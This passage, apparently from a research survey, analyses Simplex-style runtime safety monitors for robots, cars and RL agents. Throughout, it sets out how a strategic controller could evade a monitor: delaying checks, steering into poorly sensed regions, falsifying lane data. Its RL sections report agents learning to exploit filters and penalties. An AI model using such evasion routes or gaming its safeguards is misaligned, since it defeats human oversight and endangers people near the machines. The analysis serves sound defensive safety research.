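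Suppose neither number may exceed 10. A is then safe only if $y$ is at most 5, so at $(0, 8)$ the rule that Adhikary and Dey use would not allow a switch to A. B would act again and bring the state to zero. The check on the regions prevents the violation, but only after switching has driven the state from 1 to 8.

Requiring a minimum time between switches, called a *dwell time*, prevents the growth. In the example, a dwell time of two steps is enough. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives the general result that switching among stable linear systems is stable if the dwell time is long enough. Finding the shortest sufficient dwell time is hard, according to *Stability of Switched Linear Systems under Dwell Time Switching* (2014), so researchers compute upper bounds on it instead.

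The theorem doesn't cover switching between a safety controller and a strategic one, because the strategic one isn't guaranteed to be stable. A minimum stay can still help if it applies only to the safety controller, because it limits how often takeovers can occur. Giving the advanced controller a minimum stay would be dangerous, because the safety controller couldn't take over during that time, even if the plant was approaching the edge of its safe region.

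A looser version, described in *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009), limits only the average time between switches. A strategic controller can therefore behave well for an hour and then use the accumulated allowance in a burst of switching.

### A path follower with two safety controllers

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested two safety controllers on a real wheeled robot meant for jobs such as delivering parcels. The robot must stay within 1.0 m of its path. One controller aims for 1 m/s and can recover from a wider range of states, while the other aims for 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. The states from which each controller can recover depend on how sharply the path bends. The engineers therefore compute these states beforehand for each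 range of curvature, and the decision module uses only the results for the ranges relevant to the path ahead.

The decision module predicts where the advanced controller's command would take the robot. If either safety controller could recover from there, the module passes the command and records which one could. If neither could, the recorded controller takes over. During a recovery, the module may switch to another safety controller only if that controller has a shorter worst-case recovery time and the predicted state lies in its region. With two controllers, such a switch can happen only once per recovery. The advanced controller regains control when the robot enters a small region around the path where the active safety controller is known to be stable.

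Jäger and colleagues argue that this makes dwell times unnecessary. That seems right for switching among the safety controllers, but the advanced controller can start a new recovery as soon as the last one ends, which resets the limit on switches. They also argue that stability holds under arbitrary switching inside the small region, but their proof covers only the safety controllers there. Once the advanced controller is back in control, the robot's safety therefore depends entirely on the forward check.

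In simulations with an exact model, predicting one 0.05 s step ahead was enough. The team reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from the path. With both safety controllers available, the advanced controller kept control until the robot was on average 0.439 m off the path, compared with 0.406 m and 0.392 m with only one or the other.

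The real robot was much harder to protect. The table gives its largest deviation on circular paths of three different curvatures.

| Prediction horizon | Slower controller only | Faster controller only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

With a horizon of 0.5 s, either safety controller alone kept the robot within the limit, but the combination exceeded it in 3 of its 43 interventions. Jäger and colleagues traced these violations to switches straight to the faster controller during a recovery. The model didn't include effects such as wheel slip, so the robot was presumably not always in the region the decision module predicted. A second safety controller adds another boundary at which the model has to be accurate.

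The team then chose a horizon of 0.6 s for an urban track, where the advanced controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs, the network needed about one short intervention per run and never strayed more than 0.42 m. This is good evidence for that network. But a strategic controller would try to recreate the conditions of those three violations, and there is no proof that 0.6 s is enough.

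### Why the slowest decision counts

The decision module has to finish its check within each 50 ms control period. Over 81,749 checks, it took 0.0281 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst. The worst case is the relevant figure because the robot needs an answer in every period. If a check finishes late, the robot has to act without its result. A single 60 ms check would have missed the deadline but raised the average by less than 0.001 ms.

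The slowest check took 4.13 ms, less than a tenth of the period, which is a comfortable margin. But that is only the longest time observed in a little over an hour of operation, and Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis. A strategic controller might also be able to slow the checks down. The decision module tries the safety controllers in turn and stops at the first that could recover the robot, so a state that only the last one can handle takes longer to check. Such states are likely to lie near the edge of the recoverable region, where a delay does the most harm.

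Black-Box Simplex is safer when a check runs late, because the decision module abandons the check and uses the stored recovery. A strategic controller could therefore force a takeover by proposing commands that take a long time to check, but the plant would stay safe.

### When a neighbour's decision module is dishonest

The theorem for the flock requires every robot to run the architecture with a decision module that works as specified, even if all 15 advanced controllers are strategic. The formula for $h$ already depends on this, because it assumes that both robots in a pair will brake. The safety controllers also split each pair's safety constraint in half, and each robot satisfies its own half.

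Suppose two robots approach each other at their top speed of 2.5, so that they are closing at 5. If both brake, the gap between them shrinks by 1.25 units before they stop. If one has a compromised decision module and keeps going, the other has to brake and then back away until it matches that robot's speed, and the gap shrinks by 2.5 units. Two robots at the edge of the recoverable region are 3.25 apart, so they would end up 0.75 apart, below the limit of 2.

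The honest robot could allow for this by treating every neighbour as hostile. It would then have to start braking when a neighbour was 4.5 units away, but these robots sense only neighbours within 4 units. With better sensors, the flock would have to spread out. The extra distance would protect the honest robot only while it had room to retreat, because a hostile robot with the same top speed could follow it all the way to a wall.

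Cars under the RSS rules have a similar problem with traffic behind them. A car can keep a safe distance from the car in front because physics limits how hard the front car can brake, but whether the car behind keeps its distance depends on that car's own controller and decision module.

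## Learning agents trained behind a safety filter

A controller trained by reinforcement learning, usually called an *agent*, can learn to exploit a safety filter without any intruder or intent, because a filter that runs during training affects the agent's reward.

Suppose the car approaching the wall starts 100 m away at 20 m/s, and training rewards the agent for stopping near the wall as soon as possible. An agent that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², takes 10 s. An agent that never brakes cruises for about 3 s until the safety controller takes over and stops the car in another 4 s. The second agent gets more reward, so training reinforces its behavior. It never learns to brake, and without the filter it would hit the wall at full speed.

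*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a related problem called *action aliasing*. Many filters replace an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. If the filter caps a motor command at 5, proposals of 6 and 60 both become 5 and earn the same reward, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer 6. The difference between the two proposals matters only once the filter is off. Simplex should make the problem worse because the safety controller takes over no matter which command was refused.

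### Testing 880 agents with the filter on and off

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) carried out an early systematic study of dependence on a filter, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and training method. The ten agents in each group differed only in their random seed, which determines the chance events of training. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The algorithms were PPO, which learns from runs of its current policy, and SAC, which also reuses older experience and favours varied behaviour.

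The study covered four types of filter. An *explicit* filter checks the plant's state against a region computed in advance, while an *implicit* filter simulates the safety controller from the predicted state. Either kind can switch controllers, as Simplex does, or make the smallest change to the command that keeps the plant safe.

There were five training methods:

- no filter and no penalty
- no filter, but a penalty for each safety violation
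- a filter and no penalty
- a filter and a penalty for each override
- a filter whose corrected commands the learning algorithm recorded as the agent's own

After training, each agent attempted its task 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its total reward and success rate drop significantly without the filter.

In the docking task, the filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft nears its target. The table gives average results for PPO in two dimensions.

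| Simplex filter | Training method | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps overridden per run, filter on | Steps in violation per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 191 | 144 |
| Implicit | No filter, violation penalty | 91% | 93% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Implicit | Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 137 | 148 |
| Implicit | Filter, override penalty | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |
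| Explicit | Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Explicit | Filter, override penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Without a penalty, agents trained behind the implicit filter docked in 92 per cent of runs with the filter on and 34 per cent with it off. The filter overrode them on more than a quarter of their steps. As with the car, relying on the filter saved time. Their runs averaged about 480 steps, compared with 710 for agents that had learned to respect the speed limit. Training discounted later rewards by about 1 per cent per step, which favoured faster docking.

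The gap between filter on and filter off doesn't prove that training behind the filter caused the dependence. Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can arise only in agents trained with a filter, but agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty show almost as large a gap, from 73 to 27 per cent. These agents can't have learned to rely on a filter they never trained with. They hadn't learned to obey the speed limit, because nothing in their training rewarded it. Training with a filter but no penalty doesn't teach agents to obey the limit either, and the filter hides this while it is on.

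Chance strongly affects these results. Hamilton and colleagues found that the same training method produced agents that depended on the filter with some seeds but not with others. They also report four groups of two-dimensional PPO agents trained without a filter and with a violation penalty, one group for each filter comparison. These groups should have performed alike when tested with the filter off, but their success rates ranged from 68 to 93 per cent. Small differences elsewhere in the study therefore mean little, though the fall from 92 to 34 per cent is too large to dismiss as chance.

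On the pendulum, most PPO agents never needed the filter. The exceptions were agents trained with the filter's commands recorded as their own. They kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the filter on, with about 28 overrides, but lasted only 65 steps on average with it off. In two-dimensional docking behind the explicit Simplex filter, the same method produced agents that the filter overrode on practically every step. The average correction was 12.8, although the thrusters accept commands only between −1 and 1. The agents' proposals had drifted far outside that range, as action aliasing would predict.

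Hamilton and colleagues saw dependence more often with PPO than with SAC. But the SAC agents rarely docked under any conditions, so their success rates are weak evidence about dependence.

### Why explicit Simplex did best

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that explicit Simplex is the most effective filter for training agents that perform consistently and don't depend on the filter. They compared agents trained with an override penalty and tested without the filter. They attribute the result to Simplex waiting until the last moment to intervene, which lets the agent explore more varied situations than a filter that keeps making small corrections.

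An agent that doesn't depend on its filter can still be unsafe without it. Agents trained without a penalty behind the explicit filter docked about as often with the filter off as with it on, so they weren't dependent by the study's definition. But with the filter off, they broke the speed limit on 155 of about 230 steps.

The study's scores suggest another reason for the success of explicit Simplex. The score deducts 0.001 for each overridden step and at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit. With the explicit filter on, the unpenalised agents averaged 242 overrides and a score of −22.5. The overrides cut the score by only about 0.24, so the spacecraft must often have been speeding while the filter was acting. Behind the implicit filter, the equivalent agents had 137 overrides and still scored 2.0, so that filter evidently kept the spacecraft within the limit.

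Agents in the override-penalty group appear to have faced both deductions during training. If so, an agent that pushed against the explicit filter lost at least 0.1 per step for speeding, while one that pushed against the implicit filter lost only 0.001. Docking earned 1, so 137 overrides reduced the total by only 0.137 and let the agent dock sooner. The explicit filter may have trained better agents partly because it was worse at preventing speeding, which exposed them to the larger deduction. The results in three dimensions fit this explanation. There the implicit filter also let unpenalised agents speed, and the penalised agents learned to manage without it, docking in 89 per cent of runs with the filter on and 92 per cent with it off. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size to future work.

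### An agent that chooses how long to hold each command

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) had the agent choose both a command and how long to hold it before measuring the plant again. Longer holds save sensing, computing and network capacity. The agent chooses from eight hold times, up to 0.40 s for a simulated pendulum and up to 0.32 s for a pole on a cart and for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane.

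Before each hold, the filter predicts where the plant will be at the end of it. For the pendulum, if the predicted angle exceeds 8.6°, the safety controller's command replaces the agent's and lasts only for the shortest hold, 0.05 s. The reward at each step is

$$r = r_{\text{stab}} + 1 - \frac{V}{V_{\text{scale}}} + w_c\left(\frac{m-\tau_{\min}}{\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min}}\right)^2 + 100\,r_{\text{safe}}.$$

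The first three terms reward stability. $V$ is a Lyapunov function of the next state, $V_{\text{scale}}$ is a constant, and $r_{\text{stab}}$ is 1 if $V$ falls fast enough and −1 otherwise. The next term rewards a long recent average hold $m$, between the shortest and longest times $\tau_{\min}$ and $\tau_{\max}$. Haroon and colleagues tried weights $w_c$ from 0.25 to 16. The last term deducts 100 whenever the filter overrides the agent, and leaving the permitted range altogether deducts another 1,000.

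Agents using DQN, an algorithm that chooses from a fixed list of actions, were compared with a classical rule that picks the longest hold for which $V$ should still fall fast enough.

| Plant | Classical rule | Agent trained with the filter | Agent trained without filter or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.202 s | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0.212 s | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor | 0.080 s | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

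The agents trained with the filter held commands 1.91, 1.45 and 3.51 times as long as the classical rule did. Without the filter, holds were shorter by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, and Haroon and colleagues conclude that the filter is essential. But this comparison doesn't show whether agents trained with the filter depend on it, because it removes the override and the penalty together and apparently uses agents trained separately without them. Hamilton and colleagues switched off the filter on agents that had already been trained with it, but Haroon and colleagues did not.

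The longer holds brought the pendulum closer to the filter's limit. Its root-mean-square angle was about 5° in one of the best DQN runs, compared with 0.2° under the classical rule. This is within the permitted 8.6°, but it leaves much less room if one of the guarantee's assumptions is wrong.

When long holds earned a high reward, training could also end with the filter persistently overriding the agent. At the highest reward weight, the filter overrode the final DQN agents on 12 per cent of steps for both the cart and the quadrotor. The average hold fell to about 0.15 s, which for the cart was worse than the classical rule. The much better figures in the table come from the best version saved during training, before performance collapsed.

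The agents triggered these overrides because they had failed to learn a policy that gained more points than it lost, not because they were exploiting the filter successfully. For the quadrotor, overrides on 12 per cent of steps lost an average of 12 points per step, while holds of 0.15 s gained only about 2.5. PPO failed more severely on the pendulum, where some runs settled for nearly the shortest possible holds, and in others the filter overrode the agent on up to 80 per cent of steps.

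SAC agents reached long holds with almost no overrides. On the pendulum, one held its commands for 0.379 s on average with no overrides and a typical angle of about 1°. Its holds were almost as long as those of the best DQN agents, and it stayed much closer to upright. At least for this plant, an agent doesn't need to trigger overrides or stay near the limit to get most of the benefit. However, most SAC results come from a single seed per setting, so they don't show how reliably training finds such a policy.

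### What the choice of timing gives the agent

The helicopter's restart timer closed its link to the main computer so that an attacker couldn't postpone the next restart. Here the advanced controller itself chooses how long to hold a command, and therefore when the next check happens. The filter has to approve the hold in advance, but the command then stays in place until the hold ends.

The filter's approval of a command becomes less reliable the longer the command is held, because the effect of an unmodelled acceleration on position grows with the square of time. For example, a steady torque of 0.5 N m missing from the filter's model would move the pendulum by about 0.1° in 0.05 s but by about 6.9° in 0.40 s. That is most of the permitted angle, without counting the further motion due to gravity. An agent rewarded for long holds therefore learns to prefer the commands whose predicted outcomes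 are least reliable.

Haroon and colleagues tested this torque. The filter overrode the agent on 89 per cent of steps, the average hold fell to 0.08 s, and every run finished. This is good evidence that the filter can withstand a large disturbance when each override forces a short hold. But a run ended early only if the pendulum tipped beyond 60°, so finishing doesn't show that it stayed within 8.6°. They claim zero violations of the filter's limit "by construction", but concede in the appendix that their proof doesn't guarantee this. The proof shows that $V$ falls under the safety controller in a linear model, but the angle can still grow for a while as $V$ falls.

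An agent that the filter rarely overrides in training can still be overridden often later. The filter never overrode one agent on the nominal pendulum, but overrode it on 30 per cent of steps when the pendulum was 30 per cent lighter. Training on randomly varied masses reduced overrides on the lighter pendulum to zero, but they stayed at about 6 per cent on a pendulum 30 per cent heavier than nominal.

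The SAC agent flying a quadrotor in three dimensions had the most impressive results but the least protection. It held its commands for 0.302 s on average with no overrides, and this didn't change when the craft's mass varied by 30 per cent or when disturbances altered its thrust. The thrust test shows little about safety because the filter monitors mainly tilt, which thrust barely affects. The safety controller also failed the stability check for this craft. Even when it updates every 0.04 s, its fastest rate, some deviations in the linear model grow by 19 per cent per step. On its own, it kept the simulated craft flying, but with a roll rate about 38 times as high as the agent's. The agent had learned not to trigger takeovers, so its record is almost no evidence of whether the safety controller could recover from a dangerous state if a strategic controller deliberately triggered a takeover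 there.

### What a penalty for overrides teaches

Training methods differ in how they penalise overrides. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) lists a constant penalty, a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, and penalties specific to the filter. A proportional penalty removes the aliasing in the motor example because it penalises a proposal of 60 more than a proposal of 6.

All of these penalise the filter's response rather than the danger itself. In the car example, a penalty would stop the agent from cruising until the takeover. The fastest way to avoid the penalty is to brake fully at 43.3 m, just outside the takeover line. The agent then stops safely without triggering the filter. This is an improvement, because the agent has learned to brake. But it has learned to brake just outside the filter's line, which is too close to the wall if the brakes deliver only 4.5 m/s²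 instead of 5. The car then needs 44.4 m to stop and hits the wall at about 3 m/s.

The two experiments offer some evidence on whether agents learn more than this from penalties. The strongest comes from Hamilton and colleagues' explicit Simplex agents. With a penalty, their violations in the filter-off test fell from 155 steps per run to 1.2, so they learned the speed limit. Behind the implicit filter, the penalty reduced overrides from 137 to 108, but with the filter off the agents still broke the limit on 148 steps per run (in longer runs). These agents learned to trigger the filter a little less often, but not much about driving within the limit.

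Both counts use the constraints that the filter enforces. They can reveal an agent that relies on the filter, but they would miss one that avoids overrides while causing a harm the filter doesn't measure. To detect the second kind of agent, testers need a separate measure of harm that wasn't used in training.

An override penalty can also punish safe behaviour. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) notes that its drone filter tests a condition sufficient for clearance, so it may correct a drone that was not going to collide. In Hamilton and colleagues' results, one of the smallest-change filters corrected agents on about 135 steps per run, although the same agents broke the speed limit on only about one step per run without the filter. An agent penalised for those corrections would learn the filter's excess caution as well as the speed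 limit.

Haroon and colleagues also tried a penalty without an override, adjusting the penalty's size automatically during training. The DQN agents chose holds 21 to 52 per cent shorter than they did with the filter, and the quadrotor still exceeded its angle limit on 35 per cent of steps. With SAC on the three-dimensional quadrotor, the penalty alone did as well as the filter, with holds of 0.312 s and no violations. Whether a penalty is enough seems to depend heavily on the learning algorithm.

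The size of the penalty also matters. Cutting the maximum penalty to a quarter made *FAITH* (2026), a method that learns a filter and a policy for systems with many state variables, less safe. Doubling the original maximum left safety unchanged and slightly lowered the task reward.

### A floor to build on or a hidden fault

Many engineers would say that an agent is supposed to use its filter. Haroon and colleagues take this view, in which the filter provides safety and the agent's role is to perform as well as it can within the filter's limits. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this view by proving that an agent trained behind a suitable filter eventually performs as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots compete in a game, and each keeps the same filter in training and deployment.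 They learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides, which an opponent could exploit.

Training with the filter can also improve performance. When *FAITH* trained its policy without the filter, the reward fell because the policy hadn't adapted to the filter. In the drone study, policies trained on the smallest data set reached the goal 102 times when training included the filter, compared with 60 when the filter was added later. But with more training data, adding the filter later worked better.

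These results concern the agent and filter together. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that a policy trained behind a filter isn't guaranteed to be safe without it, so the filter has to stay in place after training. The paper proposes alternating steps that improve performance with steps that make the unfiltered policy safer.

An agent's dependence on the safety filter is harmless if all the premises of the guarantee hold. A car that always relies on the safety controller to brake still stops. But if a premise might fail, it matters how often the filter intervenes. In the docking task, unpenalised agents trained behind the implicit filter needed about 225 times as many overrides as those trained to avoid violations, so any flaw that affects a fixed share of overrides would affect them about 225 times as often. Frequent overrides make such a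 flaw easier to find, but they don't prepare the agent to operate without the filter.

An agent's dependence on its filter also makes upgrades harder, which undermines the original purpose of Simplex. Even an improvement to the filter changes the conditions the agent was trained for, so engineers have to test the pair again. Where a good simulator exists, Hamilton and colleagues' results favour the simpler approach of training without the filter, penalising actual violations, and adding the filter afterwards. Crashes in a simulator do no damage, and the agents trained this way were consistently among the best with the filter off. This approach isn't available when training has to take place on a real machine. Hamilton and colleagues then recommend a filter with an override penalty, and the filter-off test in simulation becomes the main way to find out what the agent has learned.

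## Monitors that share sensors and perception with the controller

The Simplex proof concerns the plant's true state, but the decision module has only an estimate of it. If a sensor overestimates the braking car's distance from the wall, the safety controller takes over too late. The safety controller usually works from the same estimate, so the takeover doesn't correct the error.

*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) gives two reasons why an ordinary filter can fail when it runs on an estimate of the plant's state. By the time the estimate reaches the edge of the recoverable region, the plant may already be outside it. The estimation error also keeps changing as new measurements arrive, so a fixed extra margin that covers it now may be too small a second later.

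A bad estimate can arise in several ways. An outside attacker may falsify the sensor data, as Stuxnet did by replaying recorded values. The controller and the monitor may share a neural network that estimates positions from camera images, so the monitor may approve a bad command because it relies on the same wrong estimate that caused it. The controller may also steer the plant to a place where the sensors and the network give poor estimates even though they work as designed. Any strategic controller could try this, because it requires no access to the sensors.

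### GUARDIAN tests every possible state

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, designed a filter for systems in which a neural network estimates the state and an attacker can alter the network's input. The attacker may know the network completely. The filter assumes only that no measurement (for a camera, no pixel) is off by more than a fixed amount $\epsilon$. At each step, it works out every state the plant could be in:

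1. Verification software computes the lowest and highest estimates that the network could produce from any image within $\epsilon$ of the one it received. The unaltered image is one of these, so its estimate lies in this range.
2. The filter widens the range by $e$, the largest error the network makes on unaltered images. The result is a set $X$ that must contain the true state.

For example, if the network's estimate of an aircraft's position could be anywhere from 6.0 to 7.5 m right of the centreline, and $e$ is 0.5 m, the aircraft is between 5.5 and 8.0 m right of the centreline.

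The filter then tests the proposed command on the whole set. Let $W(x)$ be the smallest safety margin the plant would have from state $x$ onwards, with the best possible control and the worst disturbances. The plant is recoverable wherever $W$ isn't negative. If $f(s,u,d)$ is the state that follows $s$ under command $u$ and disturbance $d$, the filter computes

$$\Phi(X,u) = \min_{s \in X,\; d \in D} W\big(f(s,u,d)\big),$$

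where $D$ contains all the disturbances the designer allows for. It passes the command if $\Phi(X,u) \ge 0$. Otherwise, it applies the command with the highest $\Phi$.

Even that command may fail the test for some states in $X$. Rober and colleagues prove that the plant still stays recoverable if the same direction of command is right for every endangered state in $X$. For example, if an aircraft's possible positions are all near the left edge of a runway, a right turn is correct for all of them, but if they extend to both edges, no single turn is. The size of the set depends on how sensitive the network is to changes in the current image, so the system has to check this condition while it runs. The published rule has no separate response if the check fails.

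The main test simulated an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s that had to stay within 10 m of the centreline. A network estimated its position and heading from images of 8 by 16 pixels. The attack steered the aircraft off the runway when there was no filter, but GUARDIAN kept it on. For about 3 m, the set of possible states extended beyond the safe region, and the filter held the rudder at its limit of 12° to the right. In a further simulation of 100,000 paths consistent with the images, every path stayed on the runway. The calculation took 0.032 s, which fits within the 0.1 s control step, but the images were very small.

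The theorem allows any command, so it would hold even if the attacker also ran the advanced controller. But the guarantee depends on two error bounds being correct. Verification establishes what the network would output for every image close to the one it received, but not whether those outputs are right. That depends on $e$, which engineers determine by calibrating the network after training. A strategic controller could take the plant somewhere the calibration didn't cover, such as an unlit taxiway, where the network might be wrong by more than $e$ on an unaltered image. The risk is greater if the supplier of the advanced controller also trained the network, since a network could be accurate on every calibration image and badly wrong about one particular scene.

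### When no single command suits every state

Six months later, *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) tested GUARDIAN on a task that violates its condition. A simulated vehicle had to get past an obstacle between it and its goal. If the vehicle may be slightly left or right of the obstacle's centre, some of its possible positions call for a left turn and others for a right turn. Under GUARDIAN, some vehicles hit the obstacle and many others failed to get past it within 20 s. A strategic controller could cause this deliberately by heading for the middle of an obstacle.

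GUARDIAN's theorem also covers only plants that have a single command variable or split into parts with one each. The filter needs $W$ in advance, usually on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 grid points per variable, the taxiing aircraft's three variables need a million points, while a quadrotor's twelve would need $10^{24}$. Rober and colleagues left GUARDIAN out of their quadrotor test for this reason.

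Their alternative assumes the worst case only for the part of the motion that the command doesn't affect. It evaluates the command's effect at the single estimated state, which avoids the indecision in front of an obstacle. This filter had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs at each of six error levels. For the quadrotor, it took 2.27 ms per step, compared with 45.28 ms for a rival filter that uses the whole set.

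The guarantee is weaker, and holds only when an additional check on the chosen command succeeds. A faster version, in which a neural network learns the safety margin, has no formal guarantee. The simulated errors were random offsets that stayed constant during each run, whereas a strategic controller could look for states in which a command's true effect differs most from its effect at the estimated state.

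The team tested the learned filter on a real four-legged robot that underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18 per cent, and they added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot entered an obstacle's keep-out zone in three of ten trials with an ordinary filter, but never with the learned filter. But the team had set the error bound to cover both errors.

### Driving to where the sensors are poor

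The walking robot's position error grows with the distance it covers, so a controller could enlarge the error by taking a detour before approaching an obstacle. Paudel and Borquez simulated a car with a similar weakness. The car measures its position from a beacon, and the measurements get noisier with distance. It has to drive away from the beacon, past an obstacle, to a goal on the far side. The noise intensity is five times as high at the obstacle as at the beacon, and 17 times as high at the goal. The researchers ran each filter 2,000 times.

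| Filter | Runs with a collision | Time steps on which the filter acted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter using the estimate | 61.3% | 19% |
| Fixed margin for the usual error at the obstacle | 0.15% | 29% |
| Fixed margin for the largest error considered | 0% | 49% |
| Estimation-aware filter | 0% | 29% |

Nobody attacked the sensors in this test, and the controller was only trying to reach its goal.

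The estimation-aware filter treats uncertainty in the estimate as part of the plant's state. It predicts how that uncertainty will change along each route and assumes that new measurements will shift the estimate in the most harmful direction, up to a set limit. The filter can therefore classify a route into poor sensing as dangerous before the car takes it.

GUARDIAN also responds to poor sensing, but apparently only once the plant has reached a place where sensing is poor. In one of its tests, a vehicle measured its distance from four landmarks, and an attack on those measurements did the most damage where the landmarks gave largely redundant information. In those places, GUARDIAN's set of possible states grew and the filter became more cautious. It kept every run inside the permitted area, while an ordinary filter did not. However, the filter's rule doesn't predict how large the next set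 will be, so a strategic controller might be able to reach a place where the set suddenly becomes too wide for any single command to be safe for every state in it.

Predicting the uncertainty makes a filter much more cautious. In a pursuit test with deliberately large sensor noise, the region that Paudel and Borquez's filter treated as unsafe was on average about 14 to 37 times as large as it would be with perfect knowledge, and the filter intervened in at least 91 per cent of runs. The guarantee is also only probabilistic. If the estimator reports its own uncertainty correctly, a plant that passes the filter's check has at least a 98.9 per cent probability of being outside the danger zone at any given moment. Paudel and Borquez don't prove a bound for a whole journey, so the risk can accumulate when a controller stays near the limit for an hour.

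### A separate obstacle detector

A monitor can also have its own perception. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) designed such a monitor for self-driving cars after reviewing fatal collisions. Most of these collisions involved software that had failed to detect an obstacle. In their design, neural networks still drive the car, but a separate safety layer runs an older geometric algorithm on readings from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The algorithm follows each vertical column of laser points upwards from the road and marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10°.

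The algorithm is simple enough for Bansal and colleagues to prove which obstacles it can't miss. In the simplest case, it detects anything at distance $x$ that is at least $ax + b$ high, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. From this they derive a speed below which the car can always stop in time. The algorithm doesn't need to classify the obstacle, whereas in one of the fatal collisions the software changed its classification of a pedestrian and then ignored them.

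If the networks miss a dangerous obstacle that the algorithm finds, the safety layer brakes to a full stop. Braking also needs much less information than steering an aircraft back to the centreline, so an inaccurate position estimate does less harm after the safety layer takes over.

The proof has limits that a strategic controller could seek out. At typical rates of beam attenuation, a LiDAR sensor that reaches 75 m in clear air would reach 7.5 m in haze and 0.75 m in dense fog. Even if it responds instantly, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within 7.5 m only from about 31 km/h or less. In dense fog, the beams from a sensor 2.2 m above the road wouldn't reach the road. A controller that chooses the route could choose a foggy one. The safety layer therefore needs a trustworthy measurement of visibility, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other work.

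They also exclude deliberate spoofing of the LiDAR, and they require a firm limit on how far the detector may overestimate a distance. Underestimates only make the car stop too early.

### Synergistic Simplex lets the layers cooperate

A detector that can't distinguish lanes may stop the car for a vehicle parked in the next lane. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by letting the safety and advanced layers exchange information.

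The safety layer sends the advanced layer the constraints that its plan violates, such as the position of a missed obstacle, and asks for another plan. It verifies the new plan before the car carries it out, and brakes if the plan fails verification. The check doesn't depend on the advanced layer's cooperation, because the car carries out only verified plans or the safety layer's own actions.

The safety layer detects obstacles with its own LiDAR algorithm but sorts them by lane using boundaries from the advanced layer's neural network. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores the rest. It does not check the boundaries, which Bansal and colleagues assume are correct on the grounds that a car that misreads its lane is already unsafe.

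The safety layer may not use any output that the advanced layer's obstacle detector depends on, because a single fault could then disable both the detector and its monitor. It may use lane detection, because lane detection and obstacle detection don't feed into each other. If the detected lanes are correct, the sensors work and the obstacles are stationary, an obstacle that the detector misses provably can't cause a crash.

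In simulation, the team made the advanced layer miss an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unprotected car hit it in all ten runs, while Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex stopped in time in all ten. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the unprotected car completed all ten journeys, Synergistic Simplex completed seven, and Perception Simplex completed one. The team tested the request for a new plan in a different simulator, where the car got past an obstacle in its own lane in 29 of 39 runs.

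### If the advanced layer misreports the lanes

Bansal and colleagues model random faults and don't consider an advanced layer that deliberately misleads the safety layer. The analysis here suggests that such a layer would defeat the protection against missed obstacles.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stalled vehicle 30 m ahead in its lane. The advanced layer omits the vehicle from its list of obstacles and reports lane boundaries that are off by one lane's width. The LiDAR algorithm detects the vehicle, but the safety layer places it in the neighbouring lane and only releases the throttle. If the car then decelerates at 0.5 m/s², it hits the vehicle at 8.4 m/s. Perception Simplex would have braked fully and stopped within about 10 m.

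The paper's own formulas point the same way. Let $f_1$ be the probability that wrong lanes cause a failure by themselves, $f_2$ the probability that a missed obstacle does so when nothing corrects it, and $f_3$ the probability that wrong lanes mislead the safety layer. When the lanes are wrong and the advanced layer has also missed an obstacle, the probabilities of failure are

| Design | Probability of failure |
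|---|---|
| No safety layer | $f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$ |
| Perception Simplex | $f_1$ |
| Synergistic Simplex | $f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$ |

Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk of Synergistic Simplex marginal. That may be fair for random faults, because a random lane error will rarely hide the obstacle that matters. But a strategic layer can choose an error that hides it, which brings $f_3$ close to 1. The formula for Synergistic Simplex then approaches the formula for a system with no safety layer.

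They also argue that using the lanes adds no new failure modes, since wrong lanes were already outside the guarantee. This is true of the formal guarantee, but Perception Simplex would have handled the stalled vehicle. The independence rule does not help, because it concerns how faults spread between modules, and a single strategic layer can falsify its lanes and its obstacles at the same time. In the simulation, one end-to-end network produced both.

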